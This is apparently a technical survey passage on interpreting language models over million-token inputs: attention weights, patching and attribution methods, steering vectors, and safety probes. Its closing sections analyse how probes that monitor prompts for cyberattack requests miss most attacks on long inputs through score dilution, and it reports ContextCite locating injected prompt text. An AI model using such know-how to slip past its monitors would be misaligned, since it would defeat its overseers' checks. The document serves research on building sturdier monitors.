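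A model can also retrieve information successfully while giving distant tokens little attention. In a separate test with 128,000-token documents, when the model read the needle correctly, the distant tokens together received only 6.7% of the attention on average and 23.5% in the peak layer. Some of Oskin's tests move distant passages closer to the question, so these figures may not apply to ordinary dense attention.

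### How to read weights on a long input

The analyst should first compare each weight with what the head normally gives to tokens at that distance. Oskin calls this ratio the lift:

$$\text{lift}_{t,j} = \frac{\alpha_{t,j}}{\bar\alpha(t-j)}$$

Here $\bar\alpha(t-j)$ is the head's average weight at that distance, excluding sinks. In Mistral-7B, a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token had an average lift of 1.7, and one that followed a two-token match had an average lift of 3.8. In one head, the values were 21 and 176. These patterns are easy to miss in raw weights. The average should come from inputs of the same length, because dilution lowers all the weights on longer inputs.

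Lift doesn't show how much the head writes, so the next step is to include the value vectors and add up the contributions within each passage $P$:

$$C_P = \Big\lVert \sum_{j\in P} \alpha_{t,j}\, W_O v_j \Big\rVert$$

Adding the vectors before measuring the length of the sum accounts for contributions that cancel out. The analyst should divide the text into passages of similar length before looking at the weights, because someone who has already seen them can easily draw boundaries around a few high values.

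A million tokens make 5,000 passages of 200 tokens, so some will receive high attention weights whatever the question is. Asking an unrelated question about the same document helps identify these passages. A passage that receives high weights only for the original question is a better candidate for an explanation.

The last step is to replace that passage with irrelevant text of the same length and run the model again, then repeat the test with a control passage at a similar distance. If only the first replacement changes the answer, the answer depends on that passage, though other heads may have carried its information. If neither replacement changes the answer, the document may state the same fact elsewhere, and the analyst should replace every copy before deciding that the weights were misleading.

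## Patching activations and attributing outputs over very long inputs

An analyst can test a guess about which passage an answer came from by replacing that passage and rerunning the model. Without a guess, the analyst has to search the whole input, and at a million tokens the obvious search methods take too much compute.

### What a million tokens cost

A head's full attention pattern has one entry for every pair of tokens. At a million tokens and two bytes per entry, that makes 2 terabytes, or 1 terabyte without the entries for later tokens, which are always zero. The residual stream of a 60-layer model with a width of 7,168 takes about another 860 gigabytes (60 × 7,168 × 1,000,000 × 2 bytes), and patching needs activations from two runs. Patching every token separately takes a million runs per layer.

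Published totals are worth recalculating. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gives the total size of Gemma 3 4B's attention patterns for 100,000 tokens as 3.84 terabytes, but the paper's own inputs (34 layers, eight heads per layer and 20 gigabytes per pattern) multiply to 5.44 terabytes.

Analysts rarely need the attention weights for every token. In a million-token input, the last token's weights take only 2 megabytes per head, or about 15 gigabytes for 60 layers of 128 heads. The compute needed for a patching run depends on where the patch is, because a change at one token can't affect earlier ones. After a patch at the last token, the model recomputes only that token in the later layers and reuses the cache for the rest, which takes no more compute than generating one token. After a patch at token 400,000, it has to reprocess the 600,000 tokens that follow.

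If the two inputs differ in a single word, all their activations before that word are identical, and the analyst can skip those positions.

### Patching passages and bisecting

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to patch a whole passage at once. If a million-token input is split into 1,000 passages of 1,000 tokens, a full search takes 1,000 runs per layer.

Bisecting the input takes far fewer runs than patching each token separately. The analyst patches each half separately, then repeats the process on the half that changes the answer more. Ten rounds (20 runs) narrow a million tokens to about a thousand, and 20 rounds (40 runs) narrow them to one.

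The search can go wrong if the effects of two passages in the same half cancel, because that half then looks irrelevant. Starting with 32 parts instead of two makes this less likely and adds only 22 runs. At every later split, the analyst should compare the effects of patching each half alone with the effect of patching both together. If patching both changes the score by 5.6 but patching each half alone changes it by 0.2 and 0.1, the model can probably use either half without the other. If the separate effects add up to much more than 5.6, the model probably needs something from both.

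### Attribution patching and its blind spots

Attribution patching estimates all the patches at once. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the altered one, and $M$ the measured output, such as the difference in log-probability between two answers. For a component with activation $n$, the estimated effect of the patch is

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}$$

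Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each component at each token, using activations from two forward passes and gradients from one backward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt. They use the estimates to rank the components, then patch the highest-ranked ones directly. This removes false positives but misses components that the estimates rank too low.

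Some of these false negatives come from the softmax. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, its gradient with respect to the score is close to 0, even if a larger change in the score would change the weight a lot. This is common in long inputs, where most weights are close to 0. For example, if a million tokens have the same score, each has a weight of one millionth. If a patch raises one token's score by 15, its weight rises to 0.77, but the gradient-based estimate is a rise of only 0.000015.

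Kramár and colleagues' correction recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, but the compute still grows with the square of the input length.

Other false negatives come from cancellation. Suppose a component raises the answer's score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocks the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections.

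On one pair of prompts in Pythia-12B, the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. The evidence that GradDrop helps by reducing errors from cancellation is mixed. Of three MLP components whose ranking it greatly improved, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

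AtP\* also includes a check for important components it ranked too low. The analyst patches random groups of the low-ranked components and uses the results to bound the likely size of any remaining effect. The same check would suit a long document, where the analyst would patch random groups of low-ranked passages instead.

### Correcting the estimate with curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ask how far an estimate is likely to be off. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, and $g$ and $H$ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation, the true effect is

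$$\Delta = g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{a remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang add the second, which takes one more backward pass, and use the ratio of the two as a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|g^\top\delta|}$$

If the first term is 0.4 and the second is −0.3, the score is 0.75 and the corrected estimate is 0.1. A score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate.

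The score contains the correction term, so flagging a component takes as much compute as correcting it once. Flagging saves compute only if the analyst reserves a more compute-intensive method for the flagged components. One option is to divide the patch into $K$ smaller steps and correct each, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$. Integrated gradients, the method behind the fix-gain score for blind heads, also follows the patch in steps but uses only first derivatives, so it usually needs more steps.

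Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, five corrected steps reduced the error by up to 82%. They estimated that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model of that size. In the hardest test on smaller models, the stepwise correction was more accurate with 10 units of compute than integrated gradients was with 35.

They also argue that AtP\* is incomplete because it corrects only the nonlinearity next to the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. But the local curvature in their derivation is that of an MLP neuron's activation function, so the comparison doesn't show that recomputing the softmax fails to help with queries and keys.

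The error bound requires the output to change smoothly along the patch, so it fails if the patch changes which tokens a selector picks. The gradient also fails in this case.

For a 60-layer model and a million tokens, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Cost | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patch each token | 1 million runs per layer | Tokens that matter only in combination |
| Patch 1,000 passages | 1,000 runs per layer | Opposite effects within a passage |
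| Bisect to one passage | About 20 runs per layer | Duplicates, and opposite effects within a half |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass in total | Saturated attention, cancellation |
| AtP\* | Up to two more forward passes and 60 more backward passes | Curvature further along the network |
| Integrated gradients | A forward and a backward pass per step, for each component patched separately | Large changes, if the steps are too few |
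| Second-order correction | A forward and two backward passes per step, for each component | Large changes, if the steps are too few |

The backward passes need activations from every layer, so at a million tokens the software has to store those 860 gigabytes or recompute them in pieces. The last two methods are practical only for a shortlist.

### Stream and sparse attention maps

Stream reduces the cost of mapping attention instead of patching it. It searches for the few blocks of earlier tokens that matter most to each block of queries, separately for each head:

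1. It divides the queries and keys into blocks, for example of 32 tokens, and splits the keys into $k$ equal stretches.
2. It cuts each stretch in half and scores each half by the strongest match between the queries and the keys in one sample block, the first that the queries can attend to.
3. It keeps the best $k$ halves and repeats the last step until each contains a single block.

Time grows almost linearly with input length, and memory grows linearly. Rosser and colleagues choose the smallest $k$ at which the model still produces the same two tokens in a row when its attention is restricted to the selected blocks. They recommend leaving the first three layers dense.

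A stretch can be dropped because its sample block matches poorly. At a million tokens, with 32-token blocks and $k = 100$, each stretch in the first comparison contains about 156 blocks but is scored on only one of them. If a needle is in any of the other 155, its stretch is kept only if the sample block also matches well, or if few other stretches have sample blocks that match well.

The paper presents Stream as a tool for million-token inputs, but its longest reported test uses 20,000 tokens. Stream removed 97% to 99% of attention links on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and 90% to 96% on needle-in-a-haystack tests with Gemma 3 1B at 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Even removing 99% would not be enough at a million tokens, because about 5 billion links per head would remain. The method would have to keep $k$ roughly constant as the input grows.

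That also has a drawback, because later tokens have more blocks to choose from and so lose a larger share. In tests at different needle depths, retrieval failed for needles near the end of inputs longer than 8,000 tokens. It is unclear how aggressive the pruning was, because the paper describes larger values of its sparsity setting as pruning more, but under its formula larger values keep more blocks.

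In one example, Rosser and colleagues compared the links kept at $k = 6$, where a 1,000-token needle test succeeded, with those kept at $k = 3$, where it failed. The extra links suggested two routes from the needle to the output, one through two blocks in the middle of the text and another through the last few blocks. They make no causal claims for Stream and note that it ignores the MLPs and the residual stream. A successful run does show that the kept links together are enough to produce two tokens, but not that any particular link is necessary. Rosser and colleagues also found that later reasoning seemed to converge on different heads at different input lengths.

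### ContextCite

Context attribution leaves the model's internals alone and asks which parts of the input an output depends on. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, splits the context into sources, usually sentences. It then deletes a random half of them, measures how probable the original response still is, and repeats this with other random halves. If $v_i$ is 1 when source $i$ is present and 0 when it is missing, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the response, ContextCite fits

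$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Each $w_i$ is the attribution score of a source. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This sparsity is why 32 runs can be enough for a context of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of runs needed grows with $k\log d$, where $d$ is the number of sources and $k$ the number that matter. A million tokens might contain 40,000 sentences. If the answer depended on equally few of them, about 74 runs would be needed instead of 32.

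This extrapolation is optimistic, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested only contexts that fit into 8,192 tokens. A typical run also omits half the relevant sentences, so if an answer needs five sentences together, only one run in 32 contains them all.

Within the tested lengths, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity. It also did well at finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, but most of the examples came from one kind of attack. For that kind, tested on Llama-3-8B, it ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. For two other kinds, tested on Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% and 85%, with only 20 and 22 examples.

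A high score means that the model used a sentence, whether or not the sentence supports the answer. A sentence that the model misread should therefore score highly. If the model learned a fact in training, a sentence that states the fact can score zero. A statement can also depend on the document through the model's own earlier output. After writing "He was born in 1990", a model can add "He is 34" without using the document again, so attribution may find no source in the document for the second statement. The analyst then has to attribute the first statement as well.

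### Learning to attribute from attention weights

ContextCite needs new runs for every response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, pay most of the cost in advance. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head $h$ in the model. The score of a source $s$ is

$$w(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, A_h(s)$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the head's attention mass on the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. AT2 learns the coefficients by predicting what happens when random parts of the input are missing. A head whose attention doesn't help with this prediction gets little influence, so AT2 avoids some of the trouble with raw attention weights as explanations.

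Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 forward passes. After training, each attribution took less than half as long as one forward pass, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights. If ContextCite uses 32 passes per response, AT2 requires less total computation, including training, after roughly 2,000 responses.

It was about as accurate as the ablation method in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Simply averaging the heads did much worse in Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients from a general dataset worked about as well as those from the task itself, so they may be reusable across tasks. However, the long documents in these tests had at most 20,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 tokens.

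Much longer inputs could make the coefficients less accurate, because dilution lowers the attention of some heads more than others and more of the text lies outside the sliding windows. An analyst should test the coefficients against real ablations at the intended length, and retrain them if they predict the ablations poorly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues caution that AT2 does not account for interactions between tokens. Attention also reflects all the likely outputs, not only the one the model produced. If "cat" and "dog" were both likely, the heads may have attended to evidence for both.

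### Two copies of the same fact

Suppose a document states a fact twice, and the model answers correctly if either copy is present. Removing one copy doesn't change the answer, so each copy gets an attribution score of zero even though the model needs at least one of them.

Random ablation handles two copies better. The other copy is missing in half the runs, so each copy is credited with about half of the total effect. But with $m$ copies, each is credited with only $1/2^{m-1}$ of the effect, or 1/512 for ten copies. All ten are missing together in one run out of 1,024, so an analyst who does 32 runs has only a 3% chance of seeing the answer fail.

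After removing every copy, including paraphrases, the analyst can restore them one at a time to see which bring the answer back. For ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few ablations and testing whether the scores predict their effects. This test works only if some of those ablations remove all the copies, so the analyst should deliberately include some that do.

### Deleted text moves the rest

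Deleting a passage moves later text closer to the beginning and earlier text closer to the question. Deleting one sentence barely changes these distances, but ContextCite deletes half the text, so a fact 600,000 tokens before the question ends up about 300,000 tokens away. In a model with sliding windows, a deletion can bring a fact into the window. In a model that merges several tokens into one cache entry, deleting a single token can change how all later tokens are grouped.

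Replacing the passage with other text of the same length keeps every position fixed. Masking attention to the passage, as AT2 does during training, also works, but the mask should not cover the attention sink. Masking has no effect in linear-attention layers, where the analyst has to skip the state update instead. A simple control for any deletion is to delete an equally long, irrelevant passage nearby. If the answer changes then too, the shift in positions may be responsible.

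### Unnatural replacements

Replacing part of the input with filler text can change the answer because the filler is strange, and deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

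A better replacement changes only the fact. If a document says a shop closes at noon, the analyst can write "five" instead, provided it has the same number of tokens. The answer should then change to "five", which is much stronger evidence than a drop in the probability of "noon". When no such edit is possible, the analyst should try several replacements and trust only an effect that appears with all of them.

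### A selector that picks other tokens

In a model with learned sparse attention, changing one passage can alter which tokens are selected, so the answer may change because of a passage the analyst never touched. Deleting half the input also leaves fewer tokens competing for selection. A selector that picks 2,048 tokens covers 0.2% of a million-token input but 0.4% of the remaining 500,000, so ContextCite may credit a passage that the model can't reach in the full text.

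The analyst can check for this by comparing fixed and free selections, as with activation patches. Fixing the selection requires both inputs to have the same token positions, which is another reason to replace text instead of deleting it.

### From passage to sentence to head

Suppose a model has read a million tokens of business records and says that a warehouse lease ends in June. The log-probability of "June" minus that of "March" is 6.0. To find the text that led to this answer, the analyst replaces parts of the input with unrelated records of the same length.

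Replacing the first half of the input lowers the score by 0.1, and replacing the second half lowers it by 5.6. But replacing only the third quarter or only the fourth lowers it by no more than 0.2. The two quarters must contain substitutes for each other, so the analyst keeps one replaced while bisecting the other, and then swaps them. After 36 runs, the analyst has found two passages of about 1,000 tokens, one in a contract and one in an email.

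With the email passage still replaced, the analyst replaces each of the contract passage's 40 sentences in turn. Two sentences matter. Replacing "The warehouse lease is with Harlow Estates" lowers the score by 3.9, and replacing "It ends in June" lowers it by 5.3. These drops add up to 9.2, more than the drop of about 5.5 from replacing the whole passage, because the model needs both sentences.

To find the heads, the analyst changes "June" to "March" in the contract, again without the email passage. The model now answers "March", and the score falls from 5.9 to −5.7. The analyst runs the edited input with the original selection fixed, gets the same answer, and saves every head's output at the last token. Patching these outputs one at a time into the "June" run takes 7,680 runs in a model with 60 layers of 128 heads. Each run recomputes only the last token, so attribution patching is unnecessary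 here.

Patching two heads separately lowers the score by 4.1 and 2.6, and patching them together lowers it by 9.8, out of a total of 11.6. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, so each head probably compensates in part when only the other is patched.

These heads may read the contract directly or get the month from a later token that has already copied it. To find out, the analyst gives the two heads the keys and values of the edited sentence, leaves those of every other token unchanged, and recomputes the last token. If the score again falls by about 9.8, the heads read the sentence itself. If it barely changes, they got the month from later tokens, and the analyst has to search the positions after the sentence. Patching those positions takes a lot of compute, so the analyst can rank them with attribution patching and then run real patches on the highest-ranked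 ones.

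## Steering and probing over long contexts and conversations

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream as it runs. The vector is often the average difference between activations on examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't. A probe reads the residual stream to detect, for example, a harmful request. Researchers usually develop steering vectors and probes on short inputs, so an analyst has to check whether they still work after hundreds of thousands of tokens.

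Whether steering weakens as a conversation gets longer should depend on how often the analyst adds the vector and on what the conversation contains.

### What three kinds of steering predict

Suppose an analyst adds a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at one token $j$ and then stops. Later tokens can read this edit through attention, because the layers above compute that token's keys and values from the edited stream. If the attention weights don't change, and ignoring normalisation, a head in the next layer adds this to its output at token $t$:

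$$\alpha_{t,j}\,W_O W_V\,\delta$$

This contribution shrinks through dilution as the text grows, and a sliding-window head loses it once token $j$ leaves the window. But the edit can also change the next word the model writes, and that word stays in the text, so a brief edit can have a lasting effect even if no later head attends to the edited token.

A vector added at every token isn't diluted as the context grows, because the current token always receives all of it, but the context can still counteract it. Suppose the vector adds 3 to the log-odds of a formal reply, and each informal turn subtracts 0.5. If the unsteered model starts at even odds, the steered model replies formally 95% of the time at first and 50% after six informal turns. Over the same turns, the unsteered model falls from 50% to 5%, so the vector still adds 3 to the log-odds. The effects won't add this neatly in real models,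 but an analyst who doesn't run the unsteered model can't tell whether the vector's effect has weakened or the context is counteracting it.

Adding a vector at every token also leaves edited keys and values in the KV cache. If $E$ is the set of edited tokens, a head in the next layer receives

$$\Big(\sum_{j\in E}\alpha_{t,j}\Big)\,W_O W_V\,\delta$$

from them. With an unedited prompt of 1,000 tokens and evenly spread attention, the sum in brackets is 0.5 after 1,000 generated tokens and 0.99 after 99,000. It can't exceed 1, so this direct contribution grows at first and then levels off. Damage could still build up, because the same thing happens in every layer above the edit, and because a model that has started to write strangely tends to continue. In a linear-attention layer, the running state adds contributions up instead of averaging them, so the limit of 1 doesn't apply.

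### Brief edits with lasting effects

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without steering. They tested Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks, including refusing harmful requests, being polite and formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the models' general accuracy. Steering five tokens usually gave stronger control than steering one, but lowered accuracy somewhat.

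These results compare each method at a well-chosen strength, not at equal strength. A one-token edit could be ten or more times stronger than the edit it replaced. Zhu and Zhu also derive how strong it would have to be to have roughly the same effect on one head. If full steering adds a vector with strength $\lambda$ at the positions in $E$, a single edit at position $j$ needs a strength of

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in E}\alpha_{t,i}}{\alpha_{t,j}}$$

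With 128 positions, equal attention weights and $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 12.8. With a million positions, it would be 100,000. A single edit is therefore unlikely to replace continuous steering through attention alone on a very long text.

The formatting tasks are the best evidence that a brief edit can have a lasting effect, because the final answer comes after the model's reasoning. Zhu and Zhu don't establish what makes the effect last that long. In one of their examples, the steered model opens with "Sorry" and then refuses a dangerous request, and the opening word alone might be enough to cause the refusal. They call for tests on longer outputs.

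A model might also convert the edit into an internal state that it maintains by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, looked for this in two models and four word tasks by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. Subtracting the vector soon after adding it removed its task-specific effect. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, at depths where comparison vectors also began to change the answer. The models had therefore not quickly turned the vector into a self-sustaining state. This experiment tests persistence across layers, so it doesn't show that steering fades over later tokens.

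In the same paper, one edit did persist across tokens. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits. When the model wrote the whole series itself, it followed the edited state about 86% of the time at each of the next three steps in one version, and less reliably in the other. The text probably helped, since the model writes down each new state and can read it again at the next step.

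### Repeated edits and the cache

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers Qwen3-1.7B away from doubting its own reasoning by adding a vector to the residual stream at paragraph breaks. The vector is scaled to the same length as the residual-stream vector it modifies. To make it, Vitenko used a pair of models that translate activations into text and back. Vitenko edited the text, replacing a predicted doubt with a predicted next step, then translated both versions back into activations and averaged the differences.

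One experiment measured whether the effect weakened over an answer, using 120 mostly easy mathematics problems and a limit of 6,144 tokens. The table gives the share of paragraphs whose first sentence contained an English marker of doubt, such as "Wait":

| Paragraphs | Unsteered | Steered | Random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
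| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect didn't fade over 50 paragraphs, and the comparison with a random vector shows that it depends on the direction of the edit. But VERS renews the vector at every paragraph break, so the experiment doesn't show that a single edit lasts. The last row includes only answers that ran past 30 paragraphs. Counting English words can also miss doubts written in Chinese, and the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers to competition problems.

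Vitenko then measured how much the edits affected later tokens through the cache, by running the text of 789 steered answers, averaging about 2,400 tokens, through the model with and without the vector. Right after an edited paragraph break, the probability of the next token changed by a median factor of 793. The edits could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and for 99.1% of those tokens the probability changed by no more than 20%.

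The cached edits therefore had very little effect here, which suggests that any lasting effect comes mostly from the generated text. The same may be true of prefix steering, but VERS edits the model about 70% of the way through its layers, so it changes only the keys and values in the layers above. An edit in an early layer would change much more of the cache.

Vitenko also cites a contrary result from *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. The two findings are compatible because VERS edits only about 3% to 5% of tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, it would receive 3% to 5% of the shift it would get from editing every token. Vitenko suggests that this sparse schedule may be why the edits don't accumulate, but did not compare it with editing every token.

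Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, also found that constant steering could produce repeated words. This study steered Gemma 2 models with single features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. Reducing the strength after each generated token made the output more stable:

$$a_n = a_0\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega n}\right)^k$$

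Here $a_n$ is the strength at step $n$, counting from 0, and $\omega$ sets how fast it falls. With a starting strength of 600, $\omega = 1$ and $k = 3$, the strength is 75 at the second token and below 1 by the ninth, so nearly all the steering happens at the start, much as in prefix steering. Constant steering isn't always harmful, though. With a vector made from average activation differences, it produced all-lowercase replies 95.6% of the time, compared with 80% for an explicit instruction. The study is small, and each experiment ran only once.

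### Using a steering vector as memory

If a vector could hold what a user said earlier, a model could keep the vector and drop the old turns from its context. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested this in Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The method records how a sentence such as "My dog's name is Pepper" changes the model's late-layer activations over three follow-up turns. It stores the average change and adds it to the activations in a new conversation on a similar subject.

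The models correctly used a fact stored as a vector in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the context. At higher strength, they mentioned the fact more often but usually got stuck repeating it. Jumle's explanation is that attention can retrieve something different for each question, while a stored vector adds the same thing every time and so mainly encourages the model to say "Pepper".

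The stored vector worked somewhat better for general leanings, such as being vegetarian. On a scale where 1 means that every reply fits the user's preference, it raised the score by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, while having the preference in context raised it by 0.72 and 0.81. At twice the strength, the main judge, itself a language model, rated 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's as incoherent. Judges from other model families were less strict and found a clearer benefit at that strength.

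A stored dislike could steer the model towards the disliked thing, depending on the comparison used. When Jumle stored "I can't stand jazz music" as the difference from "I'm a huge jazz fan", the vector moved recommendations away from jazz. When the comparison was an average of similar dislikes, such as those of rock and classical music, the vector moved recommendations towards jazz. The same reversal occurred for every dislike tested, in both models.

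The replies had at most 120 tokens, so this study provides little evidence about how long steering lasts. But it shows that repetition can start within a few words, so incoherence in a long conversation is not enough to show that edits have accumulated. The vector may be too strong.

### Measuring a steering effect by position and turn

The longest output limit in these steering studies is 32,768 tokens, about 3% of a million, which Vitenko used in some experiments. Most of the measurements come from single replies. Nobody seems to have published measurements of steering at hundreds of thousands of tokens.

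To test whether a steering effect persists, the analyst should vary only the length of the text before the final question, for example 1,000, 30,000 and a million tokens. The topic and the final question should stay the same, because a change of subject could look like the effect fading. One version of the earlier text should be neutral and another contain examples of the opposite behaviour. In a conversation, the user's turns should follow a fixed script so that every run reaches the same turns.

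At each turn, the analyst compares the steered model with the unsteered one. This accounts for drift, since a model can move away from its instructions or persona over many turns even without steering. If the behaviour depends on one word, the log-odds of that word are a better measure than its frequency, because the frequency hardly changes when it is already near 0% or 100%.

The same comparison should include several random vectors of the same length, added at the same tokens, because their effects can differ. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one of Vitenko's three random vectors cut detected doubt by 33%, while another slightly increased it.

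Researchers need to measure fluency separately at each position, because a model that only repeats one polite sentence could still score perfectly on politeness. Possible measures include the share of repeated phrases, switches into another language, and replies that reach the length limit.

If the effect lasts, these runs help to find what carries it:

| Run | What a remaining effect means |
|---|---|
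| Keep the steered text but compute the cache without edits | The text carries it |
| Keep the edited cache entries but supply the unsteered model's text | The cache carries it |
| Stop adding the vector after a given turn | It doesn't need constant renewal |
| Start adding the vector only at a late turn | It doesn't depend on earlier edits |

The vector must be off while the analyst measures the first two. Each run should start with a fresh cache, because a reused prefix could contain edits from an earlier run. In a sparse model, the analyst should also record whether the selector still picks the edited tokens.

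### Why probes trained on short inputs fail on long ones

A monitoring probe has to turn the activations at every token into one decision about the whole input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with probes that detect requests for cyberattack help in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

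The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. With a threshold of zero, the probe detects the request in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, where the average is 0.2, but misses it in a prompt of a million tokens, where the average is −0.999. A probe that averaged scores this way missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

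An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, using a softmax like the one in an attention head. Its weights are diluted in the same way, and it missed 88% of long attacks. It raised no false alarms on the harmless long prompts, although the paper introduces its new designs by saying that this probe raises too many on long inputs.

Taking the highest score of any token avoids dilution but gives the probe more chances to be wrong. If each harmless token has a probability $p$ of scoring above the threshold, and the errors are independent, the probability of a false alarm somewhere in $n$ tokens is

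$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the false-alarm rate per token, $p$, is one in a million, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 0.4% over 4,096 tokens and 63% over a million, assuming independent errors. Keeping the chance at 0.4% over a million tokens would require a per-token rate 244 times lower. Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. If false alarms always came in groups of 100 tokens, the chance over a million tokens would be about 1% at the same per-token rate.

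### Rolling means

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest average. If $a_j$ is the learned weight of token $j$ and $s_j$ its score, the average for the window ending at token $t$ is

$$\bar s_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

The window has a fixed size, so text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute its average. A single odd token also has less influence. In a ten-token window with equal weights, one score of 8 and nine of −1 average −0.1, while ten scores of 3 average 3.

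Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for searching for better programs, to design a probe. The last column below is a weighted error over all their tests, including short prompts and conversations. A false alarm on ordinary use counts ten times as much as a missed attack:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
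| Average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention, trained on short prompts | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Highest token, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Highest token, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The probe trained on long prompts had the lowest error, 2.38%, but training it cost 22 times as much because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The AlphaEvolve probe reached 2.53% without any long training data. This is good evidence that a better way of combining token scores can provide most of the benefit of long training data.

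The ranking of the best probes is much less certain. The differences between the rolling-means and AlphaEvolve probes were not statistically significant. The short-trained probes' results on long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, of which the rolling-means probe missed seven and the AlphaEvolve probe 11. The long-trained probe's results don't fit that number, so it may have had a different test set. Applying the paper's weights to its published error rates also gives higher totals than the paper reports, about 4.2% for AlphaEvolve and 3.9% for long training, but the order is the same.

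A probe that works on long documents can still do badly on conversations. The rolling-means probe missed 26% of attacks in multi-turn conversations, and the AlphaEvolve probe missed 32%, possibly because the training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. A ten-token window also can't combine evidence from separate turns unless the model has already brought it together in the residual stream.

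### Testing a probe at the intended length

Probing needs the same control for topic as steering. The harmless long prompts in the Gemini study were coding requests from the short test set, padded with related code, so the subject stayed similar while the length changed. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.7% on short prompts to 1.23% on long ones for the rolling-means probe, and from 0.3% to 7.76% for the ten-head probe that uses the highest-scoring token.

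Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short prompts. An analyst with enough long, harmless prompts can set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, which should reduce false alarms but make the probe miss more attacks. Measuring a low false-alarm rate precisely takes many prompts. The attention probe raised no false alarms on 812 long prompts, but its true rate could be as high as about 0.4%, or one in 270. To show with 95% confidence that a probe's rate is below one in 10,000, an analyst would need to run it on about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

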